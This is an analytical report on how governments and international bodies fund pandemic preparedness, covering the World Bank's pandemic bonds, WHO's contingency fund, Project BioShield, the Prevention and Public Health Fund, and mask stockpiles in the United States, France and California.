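The World Bank designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa. The bank estimated that such a facility could have provided $100 million as early as July 2014. Money on that scale began to arrive three months later, after cases had risen tenfold.

Instead of asking donors to fill a large reserve, the bank bought insurance. In the summer of 2017 it sold $320 million in three-year bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts under which insurers and other investors receive premiums and pay out if a specified event occurs. The bonds worked as follows:

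1. Investors paid the World Bank $320 million, and the bank held the money.
2. The bank paid them interest, with a large extra margin for the risk of a pandemic. Japan and Germany provided most of the money for the premiums.
3. If an outbreak met the payout conditions, the bank could use some or all of the investors' money for the response.
4. Whatever it had not used went back to the investors in July 2020.

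The safer class of bonds, worth $225 million, paid 6.5 percentage points above a standard market interest rate. Its investors could lose all their money in a flu pandemic but only a sixth of it in a coronavirus outbreak. The riskier class, worth $95 million, paid 11.1 points above that rate, and its investors could lose everything in an outbreak of a coronavirus, Ebola or several other diseases. Together, these premiums over the market rate cost about $25 million a year.

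The facility could pay out for a coronavirus only if the outbreak had started at least twelve weeks earlier. The disease also had to have killed at least 250 people in the countries the facility covered, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases had to be still growing by a set measure. AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modeling company, checked the figures.

COVID-19 passed the twelve-week mark in late March 2020 but did not meet the growth condition until mid-April. The facility then paid out $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, which the World Bank divided among 64 of the world's poorest countries. They received an average of about $3 million, and the last transfers took until September. By the time of the payout, the bank had already approved a first group of ordinary COVID-19 projects worth $1.9 billion.

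Critics had attacked the design before the pandemic. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the facility would pay too late to stop an outbreak and was too generous to investors. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which began in 2018 and killed about 2,300 people, supported her first point. The insurance paid nothing because the disease never killed 20 people in a second country. A smaller cash window, funded directly by donors, gave Congo about $61 million for that epidemic and an earlier one.

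The bank defended the facility as insurance against rare, severe outbreaks that crossed borders. The triggers had to be objective because investors would not lend money that officials could take whenever they wanted. Supporters could also point out that donors paid about $75 million in margins on the bonds over three years, while the bonds supplied $132.5 million of the payout and the swaps supplied the rest. But donors came out ahead only because a pandemic started six months before the bonds expired. If they had put the same $75 million into the cash window, officials could have used it in Congo in 2018.

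Lower insurance premiums can also reward countries that invest in prevention, according to Fan and colleagues. The facility offered no such reward because donors paid the premiums.

The World Bank dropped its plan for a second bond issue in 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021. The insurance had paid out as its terms required, but too late for a modest sum to do the most good. Waiting for proof that an outbreak is large and spreading protects investors from false alarms, but it also means missing the chance to stop the outbreak early.

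### The World Health Organization's fund

The World Health Organization (WHO) created its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015 in response to Ebola in West Africa. WHO officials can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, and more with further approval. They don't have to wait for a minimum number of deaths or for complete information.

When Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2018, WHO released $1 million from the fund the same day. By the first week of February 2020, it had released about $9 million for COVID-19, ten weeks before the World Bank's insurance paid out.

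These sums could pay for sending experts and supplies, but not for a national response. The fund had a target of $100 million and received only about a third of that in its first year or so. It relies on voluntary donations, so a year with many emergencies can empty it just when donors are receiving larger appeals. WHO can ask donors to repay the fund from money raised for a particular outbreak, but donors often restrict their gifts to other uses.

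Officials can also misjudge an outbreak or hesitate for political reasons, which is the best argument for a fixed trigger. But false alarms cost little when the first payments are small. Spending $500,000 on each of twenty outbreaks that turn out to be minor costs $10 million, less than half of one year's margins on the pandemic bonds. A fixed trigger makes more sense for larger, later payments, when the data are better and a mistake costs more.

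### Fast money without standing staff

A reserve fund can pay for overtime, travel, tests and temporary workers soon after an outbreak begins, but it can't supply experienced investigators or a working laboratory as quickly. In the earlier example, new staff took two years to recruit and train. If a reserve delivers money seven months sooner, the recruits may be ready that much sooner too, but the government still has to rely on its existing staff for the first two years.

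CDC's response to Ebola in 2026 depended on existing staff as well as the reserve fund. In late May its acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, asked for qualified employees from across the agency to help with work such as airport screening. CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) called this a long-established practice, and the agency had done the same for COVID-19 and mpox. After its recent staff losses, CDC had fewer people to reassign and fewer to cover their normal work.

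KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that American money for the outbreak had arrived at least as fast as in earlier Ebola responses. It also found that the government had reorganised its response, partly by eliminating its foreign aid agency, and that the consequences of these changes were unknown. ContagionLive's *Reductions in Funding, Personnel Will Leave US Less Prepared* (2026) reported that the country still had the medical staff, infrastructure and procedures to handle the current situation, despite cuts to preparedness. Earlier spending had paid for much of that capacity, which a reserve would not maintain.

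CDC can use the reserve only for an infectious disease emergency or an imminent one, so the money generally can't help health departments keep their staff in quiet years. Many departments may soon lose workers. CDC has awarded them $4.6 billion over five years, largely from the one-time American Rescue Plan, to hire and keep workers and to modernise their systems. Sekar warns that there may be no money for those workers after November 2027.

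Loosening the rules would not solve the problem either. Spending the whole March 2026 balance of $541.3 million would have covered less than a year of the state and local preparedness grant at its 2019 level and left nothing for the next outbreak.

### A health defence budget

In 2020 Tom Frieden, a former director of CDC, and his organisation, Resolve to Save Lives, proposed protecting the yearly budget itself with a "Health Defense Operations" designation. Congress would apply it to chosen preparedness programmes at CDC and other health agencies, and money for those programmes would no longer count against the caps on discretionary spending. The agencies would also send Congress their own estimate of what they needed, without the White House budget office reducing it first.

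This would pay for the salaries and laboratories that a reserve does not cover. It would also remove one reason for Congress to wait for an emergency.

The proposal resembles the special designation that Congress used for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which also allowed spending above the caps. That designation was open to abuse. For fiscal 2020 the Trump administration asked Congress to put about $98 billion of ordinary defence costs into the war budget to get around the caps. Health agencies would have a similar incentive to label routine work as health defence, although a short list of eligible programmes would make that harder.

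A bigger weakness is that the designation would provide no money. Congress would still vote on each programme every year, and could cut its funding or rescind unspent money. The caps did not start the decline of the two American preparedness grants, so an exemption would probably not have prevented it, though it might have helped the grants recover during the 2010s. An exemption would also make little difference now, because the most recent statutory caps covered only fiscal 2024 and 2025.

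## Money promised years ahead: Project BioShield and the Prevention and Public Health Fund

Even if preparedness programmes were exempt from the spending caps, Congress would still have to vote on their funding every year. Congress tried to remove that annual vote for two programmes. In 2003 it approved ten years of money at once for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines for use after a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack. In 2010 it set up the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which receives money every year under a standing law. Each programme lost more than 40 percent of the money Congress had first promised it. The sums below are not adjusted for inflation unless stated.

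### A guaranteed buyer

Hardly anyone needs treatment for anthrax or smallpox in a normal year, so a company that develops such a treatment has almost no customers apart from the government. After the 2001 attacks, drug companies told Congress that they had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on these products. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in his 2003 State of the Union address to give companies an incentive to develop them.

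Congress put $5.593 billion for Project BioShield into the Department of Homeland Security's fiscal 2004 budget, available until the end of fiscal 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The law that set out how to spend it followed in July 2004. The advance appropriation averaged about $560 million a year.

A BioShield purchase works as follows:

1. The Department of Homeland Security decides that a disease or weapon is a "material threat" to national security.
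2. The health department agrees to buy a set number of doses at a set price, up to eight years before it expects delivery. Congress extended this to ten years in 2013.
3. The company can receive up to half of the contract's value for reaching agreed stages of development.
4. The government pays the rest when the doses reach the national stockpile. It can accept a product that regulators have not yet approved, if the evidence suggests that they will.

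A hypothetical example shows why the money had to be set aside in advance. Suppose a vaccine costs $100 million to develop and has a 50 percent chance of working, and the government offers $300 million for the finished doses. The company's expected income is $150 million, so the project is worth starting. If the company thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that a later Congress will provide the money, its expected income falls to $90 million, which is less than the cost of development. Developers told Congress that a ten-year account helped them persuade their own managers and outside investors.

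### What BioShield bought

The first contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay a small company called VaxGen $879 million, nearly a sixth of the appropriation, to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. VaxGen missed a development milestone, and the department ended the contract in December 2006. The company kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements the government required.

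The contract protected taxpayers well, since almost all of the $879 million was still available for other purchases, but it did much less for preparedness. The government had waited two years for a vaccine that never arrived, and the promise of a large payment at the end had not helped VaxGen solve the problems it faced before then.

Later contracts went better. The table covers all the purchases from the advance appropriation except VaxGen's. The average costs are rough because some contracts also paid for development.

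| Threat | Product | Doses | Cost, millions | Average cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Existing vaccine | 28.75 million | $700 | $24 |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab, an antibody treatment | 125,000 | $530 | $4,240 |
| Anthrax | Immune globulin, half of it as unfinished material | 20,000 | $224 | $11,200 |
| Smallpox | MVA vaccine, for people who cannot safely take the older one | 24 million | $652 | $27 |
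| Smallpox | Arestvyr, an antiviral drug | 1.7 million | $433 | $255 |
| Botulism | Antitoxin | 200,000 | $476 | $2,380 |
| Radiation | Four products | 5.9 million | $234 | Varies widely |
| Nerve agents | Midazolam, for seizures | 1.5 million | $58 | $40 |

BioShield spent about 90 percent of its money on anthrax, smallpox and botulism. It bought nothing for several other threats on the government's list, including plague and Ebola, and the West African Ebola epidemic came to international attention six months after its ten years of funding ended. BioShield did not cover pandemic flu because it was meant for deliberate attacks. Some of its purchases were still useful against natural outbreaks. The MVA smallpox vaccine, for example, became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022.

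In September 2013, the appropriation's final month, the department committed at least $315 million, nearly a tenth of everything it spent on purchases. Some of the products it bought may only have become ready then. But a deadline also encourages officials to buy whatever is available before they lose the money.

### How Congress used the rest

Congress removed $2.291 billion from the account over the ten years.

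| Fiscal year | Amount removed, millions | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $5 | Rescinded |
| 2005 | $20 | Rescinded |
| 2009 | $275 | Transferred to late-stage development of countermeasures |
| 2009 | $137 | Transferred to pandemic flu |
| 2010 | $305 | Transferred to late-stage development |
| 2010 | $304 | Transferred to basic research at the National Institutes of Health |
| 2011 | $415 | Transferred to late-stage development |
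| 2012 | $415 | Transferred to late-stage development |
| 2013 | $415 | Transferred to late-stage development |

If the promise was to buy finished countermeasures, the retention rate is:

(5.593 − 2.291) ÷ 5.593 = 59 percent

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority received all the money for late-stage development, about $1.8 billion. If that work counts as part of the original purpose, the share of money that went to that purpose rises to 92 percent. Congress rescinded only $25 million, so more than 99 percent of the money went to some kind of health protection.

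Congress removed almost nothing from the BioShield account in the first five years and nearly $2.27 billion in the last five. By then, unspent money had made the account an obvious target. Congress had provided enough for purchases of about $560 million a year, but the health department averaged only $330 million, and the end of the VaxGen contract had freed a large sum. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2014 that a longer advance appropriation may be more likely to lose money to transfers, and suggested that a term of two or three years might balance that risk against companies' wish for certainty.

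### Raid or correction

To a company, the transfers look like a raid. Congress had told developers that $5.593 billion would be available for finished products, then used two-fifths of it for other purposes. A company deciding in 2010 whether to start a ten-year project had good reason to doubt the next promise.

The transfers also spared Congress from finding new money. Congress paid for the development authority's work on these threats out of BioShield until the account ran out, and only then gave the authority its own appropriation for that work. The new appropriation was $415 million, the same amount as each of the last three transfers. This suggests that BioShield money had been displacing ordinary funding, which Congress was evidently willing to provide once it had to.

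VaxGen's experience supports the view that the transfers were a correction. A guaranteed sale is most valuable to a company that already expects to finish its product. A small company with an unproven vaccine needs money and technical help during the trials, but a BioShield contract could pay only part of its value before delivery. Congress created the development authority in December 2006, the month the VaxGen contract ended, partly to fill this gap. The authority could fund a product until it was mature enough for a purchase contract. In 2014 the health department expected up to 12 new products to reach that point by 2018.

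The second reading fits most of the money better. About 80 percent of the money removed paid for earlier work on the same kinds of products, and the account still had enough for large purchases in its final month, so the transfers probably didn't stop the department from buying anything that was ready. The $304 million for basic research is harder to defend, because the National Institutes of Health already had a large research budget. The flu money is also harder to defend, even if it was useful, because BioShield had a different purpose. The purchase records also don't show how many companies decided against starting a project because they no longer trusted the fund.

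### Yearly votes after 2013

When the ten years ended, Congress returned BioShield to yearly appropriations. It provided $255 million for fiscal 2014, $5 million more than the president had requested but less than half the $560 million a year it had authorized. The fall was less severe than it looks because the old account had also been paying for the development authority, and the two programmes together received $670 million in 2014.

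Congress softened the change by letting the department carry over unspent BioShield money, which suits a programme that may have three products to buy one year and none the next. Congress also loosened the limits on how the money could be used. A 2013 law allowed the health secretary to move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield's appropriations for 2014 to 2018, half the amount authorized for the period, into development. The secretary could have moved the entire 2014 appropriation.

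Yearly funding later grew. Congress provided $850 million for BioShield and $1 billion for the development authority in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The BioShield amount was more than three times the 2014 figure, or more than double after inflation. It had roughly the buying power of $560 million in 2008, the middle of the original ten years. At least in this case, losing the advance appropriation did not cause a lasting decline.

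This gives some support to people who thought the advance appropriation was unnecessary. The Pentagon and NASA manage complicated purchases over many years with yearly money. But both are large, regular customers, and a company that makes anthrax treatments may not be able to wait for Congress. At the end of December 2025, three months into the fiscal year, there was still no agreement on a full-year budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of FY2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations* (2025). The president signed the budget on 3 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

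### The lapsed preparedness law

Congress has been much slower to renew the law behind many of these programmes. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created the development authority and authorized the state and hospital preparedness grants. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, adding provisions after H1N1, Ebola and Zika. Many provisions of the 2019 renewal expired in September 2023 or earlier.

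The main dispute in 2023 was about drug shortages. Axios (2023) reported that a House subcommittee approved a narrow renewal on party lines that July. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted the bill to give drug regulators more power to deal with shortages, and accused Republicans of refusing under pressure from their party's far right. Republican leaders on the committee considered shortages outside the law's scope, but the Senate's version included a section on them.

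The lapse had little direct effect on funding. Most of the expired provisions were authorizations of appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), and Congress kept funding the state and hospital grants without them. BioShield's authorization ran longer, to fiscal 2028, and a bill summarised by the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, would have extended it to 2033.

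Some legal powers were at greater risk than the money. They included the power to temporarily reassign certain state and local staff during a declared emergency, and the authorizations for committees that advise on protecting children, older people and people with disabilities. Congress extended seven such provisions, but only until the end of 2024. A health department that loses the power to reassign staff could respond more slowly even with a full budget.

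Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another renewal bill on 24 November 2026, more than three years after the lapse. The announcement from Trahan's office, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), attributed uncertainty among health agencies and companies that make countermeasures to the lapse. The growth in BioShield's funding suggests that yearly appropriations matter far more than authorization, though the announcement's claim is plausible because an authorization shows companies what Congress intends to support.

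### A permanent appropriation

The Prevention and Public Health Fund was supposed to receive money without a yearly vote. Congress created it in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The act provided $500 million for fiscal 2010, with the amount rising each year to $2 billion in 2015 and staying at that level permanently. A Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over the first ten years, but the final law promised $15 billion.

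Much of the fund's money goes to reducing smoking, heart disease and diabetes, but it also supports vaccination programmes and public health laboratories, which matter for preparedness. In fiscal 2023 it supplied 61 percent of the budget of CDC's immunisation programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). It also gave $40 million to the CDC laboratory programme that had handled the large COVID-19 testing awards. That amount had not changed since 2014, so inflation had reduced its value by about a fifth.

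At first the health secretary decided how to divide the money, within the broad purpose of "prevention, wellness, and public health activities". One early programme paid communities to promote healthier living, for example through safer pavements and support for local farmers. Some members of Congress objected to the programme and to the secretary's freedom to choose it.

The largest dispute came in fiscal 2013, when the secretary spent $454 million of the fund's $949 million on helping people enrol in health insurance. The department argued that insured people are more likely to receive vaccinations and screening, so enrolling them prevents disease. That argument has some merit, but the enrolment money didn't pay for outbreak tracking or laboratories. CDC's share of the fund fell from $809 million to $463 million in one year. Both supporters and opponents of the fund complained.

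Congress took over dividing the fund's money in fiscal 2014. Since then, it has listed the recipients alongside each year's appropriations law and forbidden further transfers, and CDC has received around 90 percent or more of the money. But the change also brought the fund partly back into the yearly budget process. The standing law sets the amount, while the committees that write CDC's ordinary budget decide where it goes.

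### Five amendments

Congress can change or end a permanent appropriation by passing a new law, and it has amended this one five times. The sums in the table compare each law with the schedule in force just before it, not counting automatic cuts.

| Law | Main subject | Change to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Payroll tax cut and Medicare payments to doctors | $6.25 billion less for 2013–2021 |
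| December 2016 | Medical research | $3.5 billion less for 2018–2024 |
| December 2017 | Temporary government budget and children's health insurance | $750 million less for 2019–2022 |
| February 2018 | Budget agreement | $400 million more for 2019–2021, at least $1.55 billion less for later years |
| December 2022 | Yearly government budget | At least $1.1 billion less for 2026–2029 |

*Promoting Prevention Through the Affordable Care Act*, written soon after the first amendment, puts that cut at $5 billion over ten years. The $1.25 billion difference may be due to the usual delay between providing money and spending it.

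The fund was an unusually convenient offset. When Congress cuts taxes or adds permanent spending, its budget rules encourage it to find savings over the next ten years, and reducing the fund's future payments counts as a saving. Much of the money was increases that nobody had received yet, so legislators could cancel them without cutting existing programmes or provoking the health departments that depended on those programmes.

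Congress can also cut the same future year's money more than once to offset other costs. The original law promised $2 billion for fiscal 2021. Congress reduced this to $1.5 billion in 2012, to $1 billion in 2016 and to $800 million in 2017, then raised it to $950 million in 2018. After an automatic cut, the fund received $896 million.

As early as 2012, *The Institute of Medicine's New Report on Living Well With Chronic Illness* described the Prevention and Public Health Fund as vulnerable to attempts to balance the federal budget.

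Permanent funding also exposed the fund to automatic cuts. Sequestration reduced most yearly appropriations only in 2013, but it cut the fund by roughly 5 to 7 percent every year from 2013 to 2023, totaling $671 million. Between 2012 and 2019, the fund's payments fell by 16 percent, while the state and local preparedness grant, which depended on a yearly vote, rose by 3 percent. The standing law did not protect the fund better than yearly votes protected the grant in those years, although the comparison favors the grant because it had already lost much of its value by 2012.

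### How much of the promise arrived

The original law promised $23 billion for fiscal 2010 to 2023. The amended schedule provided $12.95 billion, and the fund distributed $12.28 billion after automatic cuts:

12.95 ÷ 23 = 56 percent

12.28 ÷ 23 = 53 percent

Without the money for insurance enrolment, the second figure falls to 51 percent. These rates are not adjusted for inflation, which further reduced the value of the later payments.

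The Prevention and Public Health Fund never grew as planned. From 2012 to 2023, it distributed between $841 million and $1 billion every year. That income was fairly steady in cash terms, which is valuable for programmes that employ people, but for most of those years it was about half of what Congress had promised.

The schedule in force in January 2024 provided $1.3 billion a year for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and $1.525 billion for 2026, before automatic cuts. The first of these increases took effect, and CDC alone received $1.186 billion from the fund in 2024. If the other payments followed that schedule, the retention rate from 2010 to 2026 would be 59 percent before automatic cuts, the same as BioShield's narrow rate. Annual payments would reach $2 billion in 2030, fifteen years later than originally planned. The president's fiscal 2027 proposal to abolish the fund would prevent that. Even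 if Congress rejects the proposal, the fund's rising payments will remain a tempting source of savings.

### Extra money or replacement money

The 2010 law said the fund should provide for "expanded and sustained" investment in public health, but CDC's total budget doesn't show an expansion.

The Congressional Research Service converted CDC's core budget into 2023 dollars, counting money from the fund but not emergency appropriations. The budget was $9.45 billion in 2009 and $9.62 billion in 2010, when the fund made its first payments. It stayed at or below the 2010 level through 2023, even though the fund supplied between 7.3 and 12.7 percent of it from 2011 onward.

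The timing suggests that the fund displaced some of CDC's ordinary funding. CDC's money from the fund more than tripled between 2010 and 2011, from $192 million to $611 million, yet the agency's total budget did not grow in real terms. Its ordinary funding must therefore have fallen by at least roughly $550 million in 2023 dollars. Appropriators may have cut it because they knew the fund would offset part of the loss. They were also cutting many other programmes that year, so CDC might have lost the money anyway.

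How much the fund added depends on what CDC's ordinary budget would have been without it. In 2023 CDC received about $9.3 billion for its core programmes, including $0.9 billion from the fund. The table compares the other $8.4 billion with what ordinary funding would have been under three rough assumptions about how it would have changed after 2009.

| Assumption about ordinary funding without the fund | Expected in 2023, billions | Actual, billions | Estimated displacement |
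|---|---|---|---|
| It would have kept up with inflation | $9.5 | $8.4 | All of the fund's money |
| It would have stayed the same in cash terms | $6.8 | $8.4 | None |
| It would have lost 24 percent after inflation, as the state and local preparedness grant did from 2009 to 2019 | $7.2 | $8.4 | None |

Advocates who say that the fund merely replaced ordinary money usually assume something like the first row. That was the intention of the law, but it is a generous assumption about Congress in the 2010s, when caps held down spending on most domestic programmes. The other rows may be too pessimistic, because the preparedness grant did unusually badly and Congress had often increased CDC's budget before 2010. The truth is probably in between, with the fund replacing some ordinary money and adding some.

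In *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found that CDC's funding for public health, prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while prevention funding at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose between 2008 and 2019. The Prevention and Public Health Fund was not designed to support NIH. The comparison doesn't establish why NIH did better, but Congress may have preferred medical research to public health. In 2016 it cut the fund in a law promoting medical research, which is consistent with that explanation.

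Studies of foreign aid face the same difficulty. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2010 that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced that government's own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012 and disputed the finding. Foreign aid differs from a domestic fund, but the dispute is a reason not to assume that reserving money for health raises total health spending by the same amount.

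The 2010 law included a weak safeguard against displacement, directing the secretary to use the fund to raise spending above the fiscal 2008 level. That level was not adjusted for inflation, so it became easier to exceed every year, and Congress could still cut the ordinary budget. Congress can also move the fund's money between programmes in ways that make displacement hard to trace. Between 2015 and 2016, the fund's support for CDC's cancer programmes fell from $104 million to zero, while its support for immunisation rose from $210 million to $324 million. If ordinary appropriations moved in the opposite direction, total funding for each programme would have changed little.

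When the fund replaces ordinary appropriations, a programme risks becoming entirely dependent on it. CDC's block grant for preventive health, which states can use fairly flexibly, received all of its $160 million from the fund in 2023. If Congress abolished the fund without increasing ordinary appropriations, that grant would lose all of its funding and the immunisation programme would lose more than half.

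## Government stockpiles and the cost of replacing them

BioShield products in the Strategic National Stockpile have to be stored, and replaced when they expire. The stockpile's own yearly appropriation eventually pays for most of this, as well as for masks, antibiotics and ventilators.

Congress can rescind unspent money but not supplies that have already been bought, so a stockpile can outlast the budget that paid for it by several years. But the supplies expire, often in years without a major outbreak, and a government can then lose its stockpile without voting for a cut if it doesn't order replacements. All sums below are not adjusted for inflation.

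### The yearly cost of a mask reserve

The cost of keeping a stockpile at a constant size is roughly:

yearly cost = purchase price ÷ shelf life in years + yearly storage

French surgical masks provide a real purchase price. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), in *Santé publique*, their summary of a French Senate inquiry into the pandemic, put the cost of restoring a reserve of one billion masks in October 2018 at €27 million, or just under three cents each. Suppose that the masks last five years and fill 20,000 pallets, and that storing a pallet costs €100 a year. These three figures are assumptions. The reserve then costs:

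€27 million ÷ 5 + €2 million = €7.4 million a year

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Reserve of one billion masks | Replacement, millions a year | Storage, millions a year | Total, millions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks last three years | €9.0 | €2.0 | €11.0 |
| Masks last five years | €5.4 | €2.0 | €7.4 |
| Masks last eight years | €3.4 | €2.0 | €5.4 |
| Masks last five years, and hospitals use and pay for half of them | €2.7 | €2.0 | €4.7 |

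During the 2020 crisis, the French state spent €450 million on a billion masks. The same money could have maintained the reserve for about 60 years, at €7.4 million a year. This comparison leaves out interest, but also the harm to nurses and patients who had no masks.

In practice, the cost is uneven. A government that buys all its masks in one surge pays €27 million at the start, then only for storage until the whole stock expires in the fifth year, when replacing it costs another €27 million. By then the outbreak may be forgotten, and the replacement order will look like a new request. Buying 200 million masks every year would spread out both the cost and the expiry dates, but surge funding rarely lasts long enough for that.

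### Extending, rotating and outsourcing stock

The cheapest way to reduce the cost is to show that goods last longer than their labels suggest. After manufacturers tested France's FFP2 respirators, close-fitting masks that protect the wearer, the state raised their shelf life from three years to five, which cut the yearly cost of replacing them by 40 percent. In the United States, regulators test samples of stockpiled drugs and can extend their expiry dates. Extensions only delay replacement, and they depend on good storage. Officials told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that the country's main warehouse had to control humidity and keep masks above 10°C.

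Rotation avoids waste by sending older stock to hospitals while it is still usable and buying new stock to replace it. Hospitals' normal use limits how much can be rotated. If they use 100 million masks a year, and each mask spends four years in the reserve before they receive it, they can rotate a reserve of at most 400 million. Smallpox vaccine can hardly be rotated because it has so few routine users. American officials told GAO, which audited the stockpile in 2022, that they had no legal authority to sell its goods and had asked Congress to let them sell goods and keep the proceeds for replacements.

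A government can instead pay a supplier to store the goods and, in some contracts, replace old stock with new. The American stockpile ended its last such contracts in 2017 because officials found them poor value or of little help to preparedness. During COVID-19 it committed about $1.1 billion to new ones. Most of these covered storage, distribution or vaccination kits, and only one involved rotating a product with a short shelf life, an expensive drug. Officials thought rotation by the supplier made sense for that drug, but that for masks and gloves it generally cost more than ordinary storage. Switzerland and Finland also rely on stocks held by companies.

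### American masks after 2009

The American stockpile began in 1998 as a store of drugs and vaccines, mainly for chemical and biological attacks. In 2006, Congress added money to prepare for a flu pandemic, according to Fortune (2020). During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, the stockpile distributed 85 million N95 respirators, the American equivalent of FFP2s, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Emergency appropriations had paid for the equipment.

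A federally backed task force and a trade association for safety equipment both advised the Obama administration to replace the masks. The association's president said the administration never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. The group's members would have profited from the order, but the inventory supports its complaint. In December 2019, more than ten years and two administrations later, the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s, and most of its protective equipment dated from the H1N1 response.

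The main safeguard was a yearly review in which experts from several agencies compared the stockpile's contents with the threats and recommended purchases. They gave priority to goods that the government could not buy quickly in an emergency. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, the health department committed $4.8 billion to stockpile goods, excluding COVID-19 money. About three-quarters went to products for anthrax and smallpox, and about 0.1 percent to protective equipment.

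Crystal Watson, who had helped assess the stockpile for the government, gave Greenberg a good argument for that choice when she asked who else would buy a smallpox vaccine to protect the whole population. Hospitals bought masks every day, so officials expected the market to supply them. But a pandemic increases demand everywhere at once, and American hospitals and manufacturers kept little spare stock. In August 2019 a federal exercise based on a new bird flu showed that factories would not meet demand and that other countries would keep their masks. The health department circulated the findings in January 2020, too late to act on them.

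*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) attributes the problem to a flat budget. While CDC ran the stockpile, officials said they could not request more for it without taking money from other CDC programmes. Over the previous decade, Congress had appropriated roughly what presidents requested, so it was not the main obstacle, but the requests were too small to buy everything experts recommended.

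Masks, however, would have taken up little of the budget. At an assumed price of $1 each and a shelf life of five years, replacing 100 million N95s would have cost $20 million a year, plus storage. The $20 million is less than 4 percent of the stockpile's lowest regular appropriation of the decade, $522 million in fiscal 2013. A reserve of 100 million would have met only a third of the 90-day target of 300 million that officials set during COVID-19, but it would have been eight times as large as the actual reserve.

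Between 11 and 24 March 2020 the stockpile shipped about 90 percent of the supplies it had for COVID-19, including some 12 million N95s. The health department placed its first bulk order for more on 12 March. According to Fortune, large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April.

### France's mask reserve and EPRUS

When H5N1 spread in 2005, France decided to buy one billion FFP2 respirators and one billion surgical masks. The surgical masks were for sick people. Planners expected a pandemic to infect 25 to 30 percent of the population and allowed a box of 50 for each patient. The government also signed contracts with French manufacturers. Xavier Bertrand, the health minister at the time, later recalled his Chinese counterpart warning him that China would serve itself first in an epidemic.

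By 2009 France had about 1.7 billion masks, according to an inquiry report by the Sénat, the upper house. A law of March 2007 had created an agency, EPRUS, to manage the stocks and a reserve of health workers. The state and the health insurance system funded EPRUS jointly, but the health ministry still decided how many masks to buy.

The FFP2 respirators disappeared first. The ministry placed its last large order in July 2009, and manufacturers finished delivering it at the end of 2011. The state destroyed about 830 million expired respirators from 2010 to 2016, and its stock fell from 700 million to 700,000.

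Officials justified this by citing 2011 expert advice that narrowed the use of FFP2s and a 2013 policy that made employers responsible for protecting their workers. The inquiry found both justifications weak. The experts had explicitly recommended in 2011 that the state keep both kinds of mask. The 2013 policy did not require the state to give up its reserve, and the state never made sure that hospitals and other employers had bought their own.

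In 2016 the government merged EPRUS into Santé publique France, a new national agency with much broader duties, as that agency's first director told the Assemblée nationale.

The surgical masks lasted longer, and at the end of 2017 France still had about 750 million, many of them without expiry dates. A new cleanliness standard had taken effect in 2014, but the state did not test the old masks against it until 2018, when 613 million failed. That September the director of Santé publique France wrote to Jérôme Salomon, the health ministry's director general for health, recommending a stock of about one billion masks, according to the Assemblée nationale.

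Salomon ordered 50 million masks, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. That first order was too small even to replace the masks due to expire by the end of 2019, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The inquiry found that the health minister did not know about the decision. It also found that Santé publique France, at Salomon's request, changed an expert report before publication so that it described one billion masks as a "need" instead of a "stock".

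Salomon said France was moving to a smaller stock that it would rotate. The inquiry replied that rotation did not explain why the stock should be so small, and it saw no real reason for the decision other than money. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, however, Santé publique France's former director told parliament that some of those involved did not believe masks were useful for the general public. Since restoring the whole reserve would have cost only €27 million, these doubts may have mattered as much as the budget.

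At the start of the pandemic, France had about 100 million usable surgical masks and fewer than one million FFP2s. By mid-June 2020 it had ordered 3.9 billion masks of all kinds for €2.8 billion.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger persuaded California's legislature to prepare for bird flu and earthquakes. The state spent more than $200 million on three 200-bed mobile hospitals and a reserve that included 2,400 ventilators and 50 million N95 masks. The Los Angeles Times reported these figures in March 2020, based on state budget records and former officials, not an audit.

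The equipment had no protected funding for upkeep. In 2011 Governor Jerry Brown took office facing a deficit of about $26 billion, and the state stopped paying to store and maintain the hospitals, which it had never used, and the reserve. The cut saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3 percent of the purchase cost.

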